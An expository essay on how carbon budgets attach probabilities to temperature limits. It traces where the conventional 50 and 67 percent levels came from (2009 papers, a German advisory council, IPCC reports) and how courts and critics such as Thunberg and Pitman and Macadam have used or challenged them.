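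Research teams design many of the scenarios to meet a particular temperature limit, and some teams contribute more scenarios than others, so the scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures. Lamboll and colleagues normally use all the available scenarios because they see no particular reason to prefer one model or family. That is a fair way to avoid favouritism, but it doesn't show that each scenario is equally likely.

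There is still a case for including policy in the percentage. A small country has almost no control over the world's methane emissions, so from its point of view they are as uncertain as the physics. Leaving them out also means that the published percentages overstate the chance of staying within the temperature limit if the assumed methane cuts don't happen.

The case against including policy decisions in the percentage seems stronger for a global budget, because governments together control much of the outcome. If the percentage averaged over their future decisions, a failure to cut methane would look like bad luck, and the budget would not show how much CO2 a stronger methane policy would allow. Publishing a separate budget for each methane policy is more useful. Lamboll and colleagues likewise conclude that a more precise budget has to be conditional on the path of non-CO2 emissions.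 The integrated method also keeps policy out of the probability. Weaker cuts to non-CO2 emissions lower all of its 1.5°C budgets by 170 gigatonnes, and stronger cuts raise them by the same amount.

The 2026 table leaves out people's choices about how much methane and sulphur dioxide to emit, which is defensible, but it also leaves out the climate's response to those emissions. How much warming a given amount of emissions causes is a physical question, like the TCRE, so its uncertainty belongs in the percentage, and leaving it out is a gap in coverage.

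### The event that the percentage refers to

A probability also needs a clearly defined event, and "staying below 1.5°C" can mean several things. The IPCC notes that studies have counted CO2 up to the time when warming reaches, exceeds or peaks at a given level. In its Fifth Assessment Report of 2013–2014, the physical science working group counted emissions until a scenario crossed the limit, while the mitigation group counted emissions in scenarios that stayed below it. Some of those scenarios peaked well under the limit and so emitted less CO2 than it allowed.

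The current budgets are meant to limit peak warming, and they count CO2 until net emissions reach zero. A limit on warming in 2100 would allow temperature to exceed the limit earlier, as long as it fell back by then. For example, if people emitted 330 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2026 and later removed 200, the net total would be 130 gigatonnes, the same as the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. But with the median TCRE and the expected non-CO2 warming, temperature would first rise to about 1.59°C. It would then return to about 1.5°C if the removals worked as well as scientists assume for small amounts.

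The percentage is only approximate even for peak warming, because the standard method measures non-CO2 warming at net zero rather than at the peak. The IPCC also applies its budgets only to this century, because some feedbacks take longer to develop.

The percentage also refers only to human-caused warming, so a single hot year does not determine whether the limit has been exceeded. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024*, the observed global temperature in 2024 was more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level, while human-caused warming was 1.36°C. The difference came from El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, and from unusually warm water in the North Atlantic.

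Observed and human-caused warming are much closer when averaged over ten years. In Earth System Science Data, observed warming for 2016–2025 is 1.26°C and human-caused warming is 1.24°C. But at the median estimate of warming per tonne of CO2 emitted (TCRE), the 0.02°C difference corresponds to 44 gigatonnes of CO2, a third of the budget for a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The baseline is uncertain too. Temperature records from the nineteenth century are sparse, so the IPCC knows the average temperature of 1850–1900 only to within about 0.2°C. Lamboll and colleagues argue that this is mainly a question of definition. Future heat and drought depend on how hot the planet becomes, whatever its exact temperature in 1850, so policymakers could agree on a baseline and remove most of this uncertainty. Counting it as a risk instead has the same effect as raising the standard deviation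 of the zero emissions commitment from 0.19°C to 0.28°C. That is close to the 0.30°C case above, in which the 66 percent budget fell to 33 gigatonnes.

### Frequency or degree of belief

Nobody can test a carbon budget's stated 50 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C the way they can test weather forecasts. If a weather service forecasts a 50 percent chance of rain on a hundred days, anyone can count how many were wet. But there is only one Earth, and neither staying below 1.5°C nor exceeding it would show that the 50 percent was wrong.

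The percentage is better understood as a degree of belief. The calculation treats the TCRE as a fixed property of the climate that people know imperfectly, and the probability describes their knowledge. This is why the IPCC could relabel its TCRE range from 90 percent to "likely" without changing the range.

Degrees of belief can still be well founded, because scientists can test the inputs against temperature records, CO2 measurements and climate models. But two competent teams can assign different percentages to the same number of tonnes without either making a mistake. For 230 gigatonnes from 2020, the integrated method gives a 67 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C, while the IPCC's table gives an 83 percent chance even for a larger budget of 300 gigatonnes.

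Rogelj remarks that, under a 50 percent budget, governments determined to stay below 1.5°C will have to tighten their policies in one case out of two. The "cases" are the different values of the TCRE that fit the present evidence, not repeated Earths. Governments will find out which value is closest to the truth as emissions and measurements continue.

The odds that governments will have to tighten the budget then depend on which uncertainties the percentage covers. A 67 percent budget suggests that they will have to in one case in three. If the zero emissions commitment is also counted, the 80-gigatonne budget has only about a 55 percent chance of success, so governments would have to do more in nearly half of cases. Some of the extra warming could also appear late. A high TCRE should show up as extra warming while people are still emitting CO2 and can cut faster, but part of the zero emissions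 commitment appears only after net emissions reach zero. By then, people could respond only by removing CO2 from the air or by reducing warming from other causes.

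## Who chose 50 and 67 percent

The carbon budget formula works for any probability between 0 and 100 percent, but most climate policy uses 50 percent for 1.5°C and 66 or 67 percent for 2°C. Governments have never agreed to require either level of confidence. Scientists put these levels in tables, a German advisory council proposed one of them as policy, and the IPCC repeated them in successive reports. Courts then relied on budgets already calculated at these levels.

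### Two papers in April 2009

On 30 April 2009, Nature published two papers on cumulative CO2 emissions, one after the other. Myles Allen and David Frame helped write both, but the two teams treated probability differently.

In *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne*, Allen, Frame and Huntingford (2009) estimated the amount of CO2 for which the most likely warming is 2°C, leaving other gases aside. They put it at between 2,050 and 2,100 gigatonnes, counted from 2000. The most likely warming is a central estimate, which can be calculated without choosing a probability. The chance of exceeding it is not necessarily 50 percent, because more than half of a distribution with a long tail of high warming can lie above its peak.

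Meinshausen and colleagues (2009), in *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C*, calculated how the chance of exceeding 2°C depends on emissions. They ran nearly 1,000 emission scenarios through a simple climate model, using 600 different sets of values for its uncertain parameters. They estimated each scenario's chance of exceeding 2°C as the share of its runs that did so this century. They varied the carbon cycle and the effects of other gases and aerosols as well as the climate's response, so their percentages cover more uncertainties than those in the IPCC's 2021 table.

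| CO2 emitted 2000–2049 (Gt) | Chance of exceeding 2°C | Chance of staying below 2°C | Chance of exceeding 2°C with other estimates of climate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 886 | 20% | 80% | 8–37% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 75% | 10–42% |
| 1,158 | 33% | 67% | 16–51% |
| 1,437 | 50% | 50% | 29–70% |

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2 in the air. The second column uses one published estimate of it, which the team chose "for illustrative purposes" because it resembled the IPCC's. The last column shows the results with other published estimates.

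Three of the four amounts are not round numbers, but their probabilities are, which suggests that the team chose 20, 33 and 50 percent first and then calculated the tonnes. The team seems to have done the reverse for the fourth, choosing 1,000 gigatonnes and then calculating a probability of 25 percent. The climate model gives no reason to prefer any of these levels. The 33 percent level is special only in the IPCC's vocabulary, where staying below 2°C counts as "likely" once the chance of exceeding it falls to 33 percent. One of the paper's graphs marks the IPCC's terms along its probability scale.

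Meinshausen and colleagues did not recommend a level. They wrote that if people accepted only a 20 percent chance of exceeding 2°C, the budget would be 890 gigatonnes or less. At constant emissions, they estimated, the budget would run out in 2024 for a 20 percent risk, 2027 for 25 percent and 2039 for 50 percent. Leaders of the G8 group of large economies had envisaged halving global greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, but had not attached a probability to that goal. The team estimated that meeting it would leave a 12 to 45 percent chance of exceeding 2°C.

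The scientists gave other risk levels more prominence than the 33 percent that later became standard. The paper's abstract gives the budgets for 25 and 50 percent risks, while the 33 percent risk appears in one row of a table. Malte Meinshausen's institute, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), also illustrated its press release, *On the way to phasing out emissions*, with the 1,000-gigatonne pathway and its 25 percent risk.

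### The German council's political choice

That row became a policy proposal within months. The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) has nine members, whom the federal cabinet appoints to advise the government. In 2009 its chair was Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who also directed PIK. In WBGU's *Solving the climate dilemma*, which appeared in September 2009, three months before the United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen, the council proposed that governments adopt a binding global CO2 budget and divide it equally per head of world population. A country's share would be:

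C_nat = C_glob(p) × M_nat / M_glob

C_glob(p) is the global budget that keeps warming below 2°C with probability p, and M_nat and M_glob are the national and world populations in a chosen year. The council listed four inputs that it called "political, i.e. negotiable": the start and end of the budget period, the population year, and p. Governments would choose p on precautionary grounds, and models would then give the budget in tonnes. Rogelj made the same distinction in 2021 when he called the choice of likelihood normative.

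WBGU worked out two options, with p at 75 and 67 percent, by subtracting from the figures in the 2009 paper:

| | 75% chance | 67% chance |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 from 2000 to mid-century (Gt) | 1,000 | 1,160 |
| Already emitted, 2000–2009 | 350 | 350 |
| Set aside for deforestation and other land use | 50 | 60 |
| Left for fossil fuels, 2010–2050 | 600 | 750 |

The council described both levels as a compromise between what was scientifically necessary and what was politically and economically feasible. For the 67 percent option, it wrote that "a greater climate risk is consciously accepted" to create more political leeway, which amounted to 150 gigatonnes, or five years of fossil fuel emissions at the 2008 rate. The council also warned that people would find odds in this range completely unacceptable in, for example, traffic safety.

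The lower probability accounted for only a small part of the leeway that rich countries gained. Under the 75 percent option, emissions were counted from 1990, so by 2010 the United States would have exceeded its share by 56 gigatonnes. Under the 67 percent option, they were counted only from 2010, which left the United States 35 gigatonnes. If the council had kept the 75 percent chance and moved only the start and population years to 2010, the American share would have been about 28 gigatonnes, so the lower probability explains about 7 of the 91 gigatonnes between the two options.

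The proposal also presented the 67 percent as more certain than it was. That figure holds for the default estimate of climate sensitivity in the 2009 paper. With the paper's other estimates, the chance of staying below 2°C on the same emissions ranges from 49 to 84 percent. WBGU acknowledged that models can't determine the budget exactly, but it gave each country's budget as a single figure. Germany's was 9 gigatonnes, enough for ten years at its 2008 rate of emissions.

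Governments did not adopt a global budget at Copenhagen, so they did not have to choose a value for p.

### How "likely" came to mean two in three

At their 2011 conference in Durban, the parties to the UNFCCC noted a gap between their pledges for 2020 and emission pathways "consistent with having a likely chance" of holding warming below either 2°C or 1.5°C. They didn't define "likely", but on the IPCC's scale it means a probability of at least 66 percent. The phrase is in the preamble of a decision, so it created no obligation, but it is still the closest governments have come to jointly stating a required confidence level.

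A carbon budget is a maximum, so converting "likely" into tonnes gives the largest amount of CO2 that still makes staying below 2°C "likely". That amount corresponds to a 66 percent chance, the bottom of the word's range. A government that wanted a 90 percent chance could also say it wanted a "likely" one, and the conversion would give it a budget with only a 66 percent chance.

The IPCC first published carbon budgets in 2013, in the physical science part of its Fifth Assessment Report. It gave the total CO2 that people could emit, counted from the late nineteenth century, for three chances of staying below 2°C:

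| Chance of staying below 2°C | Warming from CO2 alone (Gt) | With other gases and aerosols (Gt) |
|---|---|---|
| more than 33% | 5,760 | 3,300 |
| more than 50% | 4,440 | 3,010 |
| more than 66% | 3,670 | 2,900 |

People had already emitted about 1,890 gigatonnes by 2011. The middle column has little practical use because people are unlikely to eliminate all warming from other sources. AirClim's *Global warming unequivocal* describes it as more of a theoretical maximum.

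The 33, 50 and 66 percent levels come from the IPCC's likelihood scale, where "about as likely as not" runs from 33 to 66 percent. The IPCC used the two ends of that category and a point near its middle. These are reasonable places to sample a distribution, and they let authors translate between numbers and words, but they don't reflect any judgement about how much climate risk people should accept. The later change from 66 to 67 percent only rounds two thirds differently.

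The IPCC's 2014 synthesis report also listed budgets by the share of climate model simulations that stayed below a limit, again at 33, 50 and 66 percent. These shares are not necessarily probabilities, although the same three percentages stood for both, because modelling teams do not design their models as a random sample of possible climates. Meinshausen and colleagues had made the same point, writing that "no probability statement can be derived" from their own runs that imitated the large climate models.

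### What governments approved

IPCC authors write the reports, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so the percentages did have political approval. Representatives of 116 governments debated the 2013 summary in Stockholm over four days and nights, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2013), which reports on United Nations environmental meetings.

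The carbon budget was one of the contested parts of the Stockholm report. According to *How to Slice a Global Carbon Pie?*, a news article on the report, the draft of the "fought-over paragraph" put the limit at about 1 trillion tons of carbon for "the best chance" of staying below 2°C. That is about 3,670 gigatonnes of CO2, the amount that the final summary pairs with a probability of more than 66 percent. So "the best chance" meant a two-in-three chance, the highest of the three probabilities in the summary.

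People can dispute a carbon budget without disputing its probability. Climate Central, an American organisation that reports on climate science, wrote that the IPCC's budget framing was starkly at odds with the history of climate negotiations. Governments had bargained over near-term emission cuts without agreeing on a long-term emissions goal. A fixed total raises the question of who may emit how much, whether the budget's probability is 50 or 66 percent.

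When the governments approved the table, they accepted that certain amounts of CO2 go with certain probabilities, but they did not choose which probability to aim for. They could disagree about that choice and still approve the table, and listing several levels side by side probably made agreement easier.

The same applies to 2021, when governments approved the summary that introduced the current five columns. They finished on 6 August, and IISD's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) records that many delegates expected the document to be a key input for negotiations in Glasgow that November. The IPCC kept 33, 50 and 67 percent from earlier reports. Rogelj explains that it added 17 and 83 percent to show readers how uncertain the central estimate is, since the two enclose the middle 66 percent of the distribution. The 83 percent column was therefore meant as one end of an error bar, but it looks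 the same as a stricter policy option, and people have since used it as one.

Readers can also mistake a row in a table for a recommendation. When the 2021 budgets came out, one critic told Rogelj on Twitter that the IPCC was legitimising another 500 gigatonnes of emissions by calling them consistent with a 50 percent chance of staying within 1.5°C. Rogelj replied that the IPCC's task was to assess the evidence openly and comprehensively, and that he hoped the situation would change how people use the reports.

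### The scenario categories

The IPCC came closer to choosing a level in 2022, in its report on reducing emissions. The authors had more than a thousand emission scenarios to summarise and sorted them by the warming they lead to. Each category needed a temperature and a probability. These are the four strictest:

| Category | Chance of staying below the limit all century | Chance of being below it in 2100 |
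|---|---|---|
| C1: 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot | at least 33% | more than 50% |
| C2: 1.5°C after a high overshoot | less than 33% | more than 50% |
| C3: 2°C | more than 67% | |
| C4: 2°C | more than 50% | |

The IPCC's headline statements about what it takes to limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C mostly draw on categories C1 and C3, which is how 1.5°C became paired with 50 percent and 2°C with 67 percent. The less strict categories, for 2.5°C, 3°C and 4°C, also use 50 percent, so the 67 percent for 2°C is the exception.

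The 50 percent in C1 applies to the year 2100, which makes it weaker than it looks. A scenario can belong to C1 even if it has a two-in-three chance of passing 1.5°C before then, provided any excess is small and temporary. A carbon budget for a 50 percent chance refers to peak warming, so it is a different standard, though people describe both as "1.5°C with a 50 percent chance".

The lower confidence level for 1.5°C also has a practical origin. In its 2018 special report on 1.5°C, the IPCC noted that none of the available scenarios had more than a 66 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. If the IPCC had required the same likelihood for 1.5°C as for 2°C, the 1.5°C category would have been empty. The 50 percent level therefore partly reflects what modellers could still make their scenarios achieve. WBGU had presented a similar concession to feasibility as a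 political decision in 2009, whereas the IPCC's reports include it in the definition of a category.

### What governments left out of the Paris Agreement

When governments negotiated the Paris Agreement in 2015, the IPCC's budgets for 33, 50 and 66 percent were available to them. They attached no probability to "well below" 2°C or to the efforts towards 1.5°C. In the decision that adopted the agreement, they described the same kind of emissions gap as in Durban but left out the reference to a likely chance. They also invited the IPCC to report on emission pathways for 1.5°C, again without naming a probability, which left the choice to the scientists who wrote that report.

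The Paris Agreement doesn't say how likely the world must be to stay within its temperature limits, so researchers have had to supply the probabilities. In the 2022 preprint of their budget study, Lamboll and colleagues write that people generally interpret the limits as a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C and a 66 to 90 percent chance of staying below 2°C. They cite a 2022 paper by Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and three co-authors, one of whom, Joeri Rogelj, also worked on the preprint. The preprint's 2°C budget from the start of 2022 is 990 gigatonnes (25 years of emissions) for a 66 percent chance and 550 gigatonnes (14 years) for a 90 percent chance.

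The case for a level above 66 percent is that the Paris Agreement changed the wording of the goal. Governments had previously aimed to stay "below 2°C", which was usually taken to mean a "likely" chance of doing so. For "well below 2°C" to be stricter, either the probability must rise or the temperature must fall. Raising the probability to 90 percent would make it "very likely" on the IPCC's scale.

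The wording itself fits a lower temperature better, because "well below" describes how far warming should stay from 2°C. But a lower limit such as 1.7°C or 1.75°C still needs a probability, and the text offers none. The choice between these readings matters a great deal. These are the resulting budgets in the 2026 table in Earth System Science Data:

| Reading of "well below 2°C" | Budget from the start of 2026 (Gt) | Years at 42 Gt a year |
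|---|---|---|
| 67% chance of staying below 2°C | 860 | 20 |
| 90% chance of staying below 2°C | 600 | 14 |
| 50% chance of staying below 1.7°C | 500 | 12 |
| 67% chance of staying below 1.7°C | 390 | 9 |

The strictest of these budgets is less than half the size of the most lenient, and a government could defend any of them as its interpretation of the same two words.

The 50 percent chance for 1.5°C has no firmer basis in the Paris Agreement. It fits the softer promise to "pursue efforts", since efforts can fail, but governments can also pursue efforts towards a 67 percent chance. Four years before the agreement, they had spoken of a "likely chance" of staying below 1.5°C.

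### The German Constitutional Court

No probability had been agreed, so the conventional levels reached the courts through expert calculations. In Germany, these came from the German Advisory Council on the Environment (SRU), which is separate from WBGU. In 2020, the SRU interpreted the Paris goal as a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C. It took the matching global budget from the IPCC and calculated Germany's share by population, which came to 6.7 gigatonnes of CO2 from 2020.

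SRU's method closely resembles the one WBGU proposed in 2009, but the later start year again changed the result substantially. Under WBGU's 67 percent option for 2°C, Germany would have used up its 9 gigatonnes by about 2020 if it had kept emitting at the 2008 rate. SRU used the same probability and a stricter temperature limit, but still arrived at 6.7 gigatonnes because it began the equal division in 2020 and the IPCC's estimates of the global budget had grown since 2009.

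On 24 March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 was unconstitutional because it lacked sufficient rules for reducing emissions after 2030. Young people had brought several of the complaints. The Act required Germany to cut emissions by at least 55 percent between 1990 and 2030. The judges found that the emissions it allowed up to 2030 would use up most of the 6.7-gigatonne budget. People would then have to make drastic cuts in the 2030s, which would severely restrict their freedom.

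The judges noted that the global budget could turn out larger or smaller than the IPCC's estimate, and that dividing it among countries involves value judgements. They therefore did not treat the 6.7 gigatonnes as an exact ceiling, and they did not find that parliament had violated the constitution merely by allowing most of it to be used. But they held that lawmakers must take sufficiently reliable indications of possible serious or irreversible harm into account, even if the science is uncertain. The IPCC's estimates qualified because they came from a quality-controlled process that disclosed the remaining uncertainty.

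The judges explained why the Paris temperature goal was binding on parliament, which had written it into the Act. They adopted the 67 percent along with SRU's calculation and did not rule on what chance of success the constitution requires. In the IPCC's 2021 table, the budget for 1.7°C is about a fifth larger at 50 percent than at 67 percent. The same increase would raise Germany's budget from 6.7 gigatonnes to about 8.1 and more than double what the Act would have left for the years after 2030.

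Parliament amended the Act within months. It raised the 2030 target to 65 percent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045, but did not add a carbon budget or a probability.

### The European Court of Human Rights

On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights decided a case that KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, had brought against Switzerland. By 16 votes to one, the judges found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life because its climate rules had critical gaps, including the lack of a quantified limit on national emissions. The court held that states should set a date for carbon neutrality and an overall remaining carbon budget up to that date, or quantify their future emissions in an equivalent way.

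Switzerland had argued that no established method exists for working out one country's carbon budget. The judges were not convinced, citing the importance the IPCC attaches to carbon budgets and the German court's rejection of a similar argument. They addressed whether a state can quantify its share at all, but did not decide how certain it must be that the resulting limit is low enough.

The association had submitted an estimate of Switzerland's remaining carbon budget at two probabilities of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Dividing the global budget equally per head from 2020 gave Switzerland 0.44 gigatonnes of CO2 for a 67 percent chance and 0.33 gigatonnes for an 83 percent chance. With the planned reductions, the country would use up the larger amount by around 2034 and the smaller by around 2030. The judges cited both figures and concluded that Switzerland was allowing more emissions than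 even an equal share per head would permit.

Switzerland has about 0.11 percent of the world's population, and the two amounts are its share of the 400 and 300 gigatonnes in the IPCC's 2021 table. The IPCC had added the 83 percent column to show the width of a distribution, but the column had since become a possible standard for a state's legal duties.

Switzerland exceeded its share at both levels, so the judges did not have to choose between them. The result would have been closer at 50 percent. The same share of the IPCC's 500-gigatonne budget for that level is about 0.55 gigatonnes. Switzerland would use that up in the early 2040s on a rough extension of its planned cuts, less than ten years before its net-zero target date. A state with somewhat faster cuts could stay within its share at 50 percent but exceed it at 67, and the judges did not say which level would count.

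## Whether these levels are strict enough

Many critics think a 50 percent chance of staying within a temperature limit is far too low. The Swedish activist Greta Thunberg told world leaders at a United Nations summit in New York on 23 September 2019 that a 50 percent risk was "simply not acceptable to us", the people who would have to live with the consequences (Firstpost, 2019). Andy Pitman and Ian Macadam made the case at more length in a briefing note for Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes (2021), days after the IPCC published its 2021 budgets.

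The argument for stricter levels is that exceeding the warming limit would do grave damage, some of it irreversible, and people normally insist on much better than even odds when lives are at stake. On this view, a carbon budget that gives only a 50 percent chance of staying within the limit is unacceptable, and governments should adopt one of the smaller budgets that give a higher chance.

The stricter budgets were not very strict either. According to Illinois Public Media's *'This Is All Wrong,' Greta Thunberg Tells World Leaders*, Thunberg cited an IPCC budget of 420 gigatonnes of CO2 from the start of 2018, which would preserve the "best chance" of meeting the 1.5°C goal. That budget gave a 67 percent chance of meeting the goal, leaving a one-in-three chance of missing it.

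### How much harm begins at the limit

Pitman and Macadam base the first step mainly on tipping points, large and irreversible changes in the climate system. They write that warming of around 1.5°C to 2°C could trigger the irreversible loss of ice from West Antarctica, the loss of Arctic summer sea ice and the destruction of coral reefs, including the Great Barrier Reef. Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet would eventually raise sea levels by several metres.

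However, warming of 1.51°C is not comparable to a plane crash, because governments negotiated the 1.5°C limit and no known process starts at exactly that temperature. Pitman and Macadam themselves call the temperatures of tipping points highly uncertain, and they note that a short overshoot may not trigger some of these tipping points.

When the temperature of a tipping point is uncertain, the risk of triggering it rises gradually with warming. Suppose an ice sheet will collapse at some temperature between 1.5°C and 2°C, with every temperature in that range equally likely. Warming of 1.51°C then has a 2 percent chance of triggering the collapse, 1.6°C has a 20 percent chance and 1.9°C an 80 percent chance. Passing the limit by a hundredth of a degree adds little risk, even though the collapse would be a disaster. The first step of the argument therefore holds for warming well past the limit,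 but not for every breach of it.

Anderson and Bows (2011), in *Beyond 'dangerous' climate change*, argue that the harm at 2°C is also worse than governments assumed when they chose that limit. They say 2°C now marks the boundary between "dangerous" and "extremely dangerous" climate change, so a low probability of exceeding it matters much more. If they are right, governments can respond by lowering the limit as well as by requiring a higher probability of staying below it. In Paris, governments added the 1.5°C goal but still named no probability.

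### Odds from medicine and aviation

Pitman and Macadam compare the risk in carbon budgets with the risks of vaccines and flying. Many people hesitate over a vaccine with a 1 in 100,000 risk of bad side effects. A 1 in a million risk of a crash at Heathrow would mean roughly one crash every four years, and people expect flying to be safer than that. Even the IPCC's 83 percent budgets leave a 17 percent risk of exceeding the warming limit.

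The aviation figure is the probability of a disaster, while the 17 percent is the probability of exceeding a warming limit, perhaps by very little. A fairer comparison would use the probability of clearly disastrous warming, but even that might not show that the present levels are strict enough. A 1 percent chance of a climate disaster would be 1,000 times as high as the vaccine risk, and people who tolerated it would be accepting a risk that covers everybody at once.

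The two cases also differ in consent. A passenger can decide not to fly, and gets the benefit of the flight as well as the risk. Thunberg complained that older people were accepting a risk that younger people would bear. This part of her argument doesn't depend on how bad 1.51°C is, and the aviation reply doesn't address it.

Carbon budgets can't offer odds as good as aviation's in any case. Pitman and Macadam say it is difficult to calculate how much CO2 people could still emit with only a 1 in 100,000 risk of exceeding 2°C. Extending the 2026 budget method to that risk level gives somewhat more than 200 gigatonnes, or five to six years of emissions. But this figure depends on the extreme end of the bell curve for the TCRE, and the IPCC's evidence is mainly about the middle. The figure also leaves out the zero emissions commitment. With that included, a rough calculation gives a chance of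 a few in a thousand of exceeding 2°C even if net CO2 emissions had stopped at the start of 2026. That is hundreds of times the vaccine risk, so no budget could meet the standard.

### What governments' own words imply

Anderson and Bows reach a stricter level by starting from what governments have said, rather than by comparing climate change with other risks. In the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, countries pledged to "hold the increase in global temperature below 2 degrees Celsius". That same year, the British government wrote that temperatures "must rise no more than 2°C", and its climate secretary, Ed Miliband, spoke of "a maximum of two degrees".

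None of these statements includes a probability, so Anderson and Bows translate them using the IPCC's likelihood scale. They conclude that, even on a very cautious reading, the statements imply a chance of exceeding 2°C of no more than 5 to 33 percent. The analysis behind Britain's legislated carbon budgets assumed a 63 percent chance of exceeding it.

A government that tells the public that warming must not pass 2°C, and then plans for emissions that will more likely than not take it past 2°C, owes the public an explanation. Translating "must" into the IPCC's terms is open to challenge, because those terms describe how likely an outcome is, while a minister who says "must" is stating an aim, and people often aim at things they will probably not achieve. But the gap between what such a government says and what it plans is too wide for this to explain.

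The Committee on Climate Change, which advises the government on Britain's carbon budgets, had openly acknowledged this. Anderson and Bows quote it as writing in 2008 that it was no longer possible to avoid more than 2°C of warming "with high likelihood". They argue that the gap also matters for adaptation, because people who design buildings and water systems for 2°C will be unprepared if the more likely outcome is higher.

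### When the strict budgets are already spent

The most practical objection to a stricter level is that it may no longer be achievable. *Mitigating climate change through reductions in greenhouse gas emissions*, a 2009 policy brief from CCCEP, a British research centre on climate economics, called much deeper cuts by 2020 politically unfeasible and probably prohibitively expensive. CCCEP thought that the emission paths then regarded as feasible might give the world no more than a 50-50 chance of keeping warming within 2°C.

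Seventeen years later, the objection is much stronger for 1.5°C than for 2°C. The table below uses the 2026 budgets from Earth System Science Data. It shows when net CO2 emissions would have to reach zero if they had started to fall in a straight line from 42 gigatonnes a year at the beginning of 2026:

| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 1.5°C (Gt) | Net zero by | Budget for 2°C (Gt) | Net zero by |
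|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 130 | 2032 | 1,050 | 2076 |
| 67% | 80 | 2029 | 860 | 2066 |
| 83% | 30 | 2027 | 690 | 2058 |
| 90% | 10 | 2026 | 600 | 2054 |

At 1.5°C, the two strictest budgets are already used up, and the 67 percent budget would require net emissions to end within about three years. At 2°C, moving from a 67 to a 90 percent chance brings the deadline for net zero forward by 12 years, to the 2050s, when many countries already plan to reach it. Lamboll and colleagues' 90 percent budget for 2°C, which covers more uncertainties, would leave only about 375 gigatonnes at the start of 2026. Emissions falling in a straight line would then have to reach zero around 2043, which is hard but still possible.

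Pitman and Macadam made the strict levels look harder to meet than they were. They gave the end of 2027 as the net-zero date for an 83 percent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and around 2040 for the same chance of limiting it to 2°C. Those are roughly the dates when constant emissions would use up the budgets. A steady decline to zero emits half as much over the same period, so a decline starting in mid-2021 could have taken until about 2033 for 1.5°C and 2063 for 2°C. They also wrote that net zero by 2050 was almost certainly too slow for a high probability of staying below 2°C, unless most of the cuts came in the first decade. But a straight-line cut to zero by 2050 would have emitted about 570 gigatonnes of CO2, well within the 840 that then remained of the 83 percent budget for 2°C.

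Pitman and Macadam answer the feasibility objection by arguing that the climate does not respond to political difficulty. They blame governments for failing to act on IPCC reports from 1995 onwards. If officials lower the required probability whenever the old one becomes hard to meet, they can delay and still comply on paper, and the rule never forces them to cut emissions.

Still, a required probability gives no guidance if no available policy can reach it, because a rapid cut then fails the test just as no cut does. Governments would then need a second rule, such as choosing the policy with the highest chance of success. They could also admit that temperature will probably exceed the limit and plan to bring it back down, as Anderson and Bows' demand for candour suggests.

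A looser level might also protect the climate better if it makes governments sufficiently more likely to comply. Suppose that governments that abandon a 1.5°C budget emit 340 gigatonnes from 2026, which leaves a 17 percent chance of staying below the limit. An 80-gigatonne budget that they follow with probability q gives an overall chance of 0.67q + 0.17(1 − q). A 130-gigatonne budget that they follow with probability r gives 0.50r + 0.17(1 − r). The stricter budget does better as long as q is more than about two thirds of r. For example, if governments had a 60 percent chance of following the looser budget, the stricter one would do better if they had at least a 40 percent chance of following it.

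There is little direct evidence on how strictness affects compliance. Britain based its legally binding carbon budgets on a 63 percent chance of exceeding 2°C, but nobody knows whether Parliament would have passed a stricter proposal.

### One amount of CO2, several descriptions

The arguments so far have been about the probability, with the limit taken as fixed. In the 2026 budgets, 130 gigatonnes gives a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C and a 90 percent chance of staying below 1.6°C. A government that planned to emit its share of that amount could truthfully say either that it had an even chance of staying below 1.5°C or that it was "very likely" to stay below 1.6°C, and the effect on the climate would be the same.

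A tenth of a degree makes such a difference because the published percentages count only the TCRE, whose effect this close to the limit is just 0.06°C either way. Adding a tenth of a degree to the limit therefore moves it past most of the possible outcomes. The last column of this table is a rough calculation that adds the IPCC's uncertainty in the zero emissions commitment:

| Temperature limit | Chance with 130 Gt, TCRE only | Chance with the zero emissions commitment added |
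|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 50% | 50% |
| 1.6°C | 90% | about 67% |
| 1.7°C | more than 90% | about 80% |
| 1.8°C | more than 90% | about 90% |

With the wider coverage, the limit for a 90 percent chance is about 1.8°C, not 1.6°C. So a government can make the same emissions sound safer by raising the limit slightly, quoting a percentage with narrow coverage, or both.

At the conventional confidence levels, a budget of 860 gigatonnes gives a 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C and a 50 percent chance of staying below 1.9°C. The first description sounds more careful, but both permit the same emissions. Anyone who rejects even odds on principle would have to reject the second description but could accept the first.

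A probability can therefore be too low or too high only relative to a given limit. Thunberg's objection makes sense because she held the limit at 1.5°C, and for a fixed limit, a higher probability means less CO2. When policies have different limits, comparing tonnes of CO2 or the chances of staying below several temperatures is more useful than comparing the policies' stated percentages.

### How bad the failures are

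A single limit with a single probability also doesn't show how large a failure could be. Two hypothetical policies could each have a 67 percent chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Under the first, governments cut emissions early, while under the second they emit more and count on removing CO2 from the air later. If the removal technology fails, warming goes much higher.

| Outcome | Early cuts | Later removal |
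|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 67% | 67% |
| 2.2°C | 33% | 13% |
| 3°C | 0% | 20% |

A rule that requires a 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C accepts both early cuts and later removal. Yet later removal has a one-in-five chance of exceeding the limit by a full degree, a risk that early cuts avoid. The average excess is about 0.07°C for early cuts and 0.23°C for later removal. This average is E[max(X − L, 0)], where X is the warming and L is the limit, so every outcome below the limit counts as zero. If later removal had a 68 percent chance of staying below 2°C, a government that looked only at the odds would prefer it.

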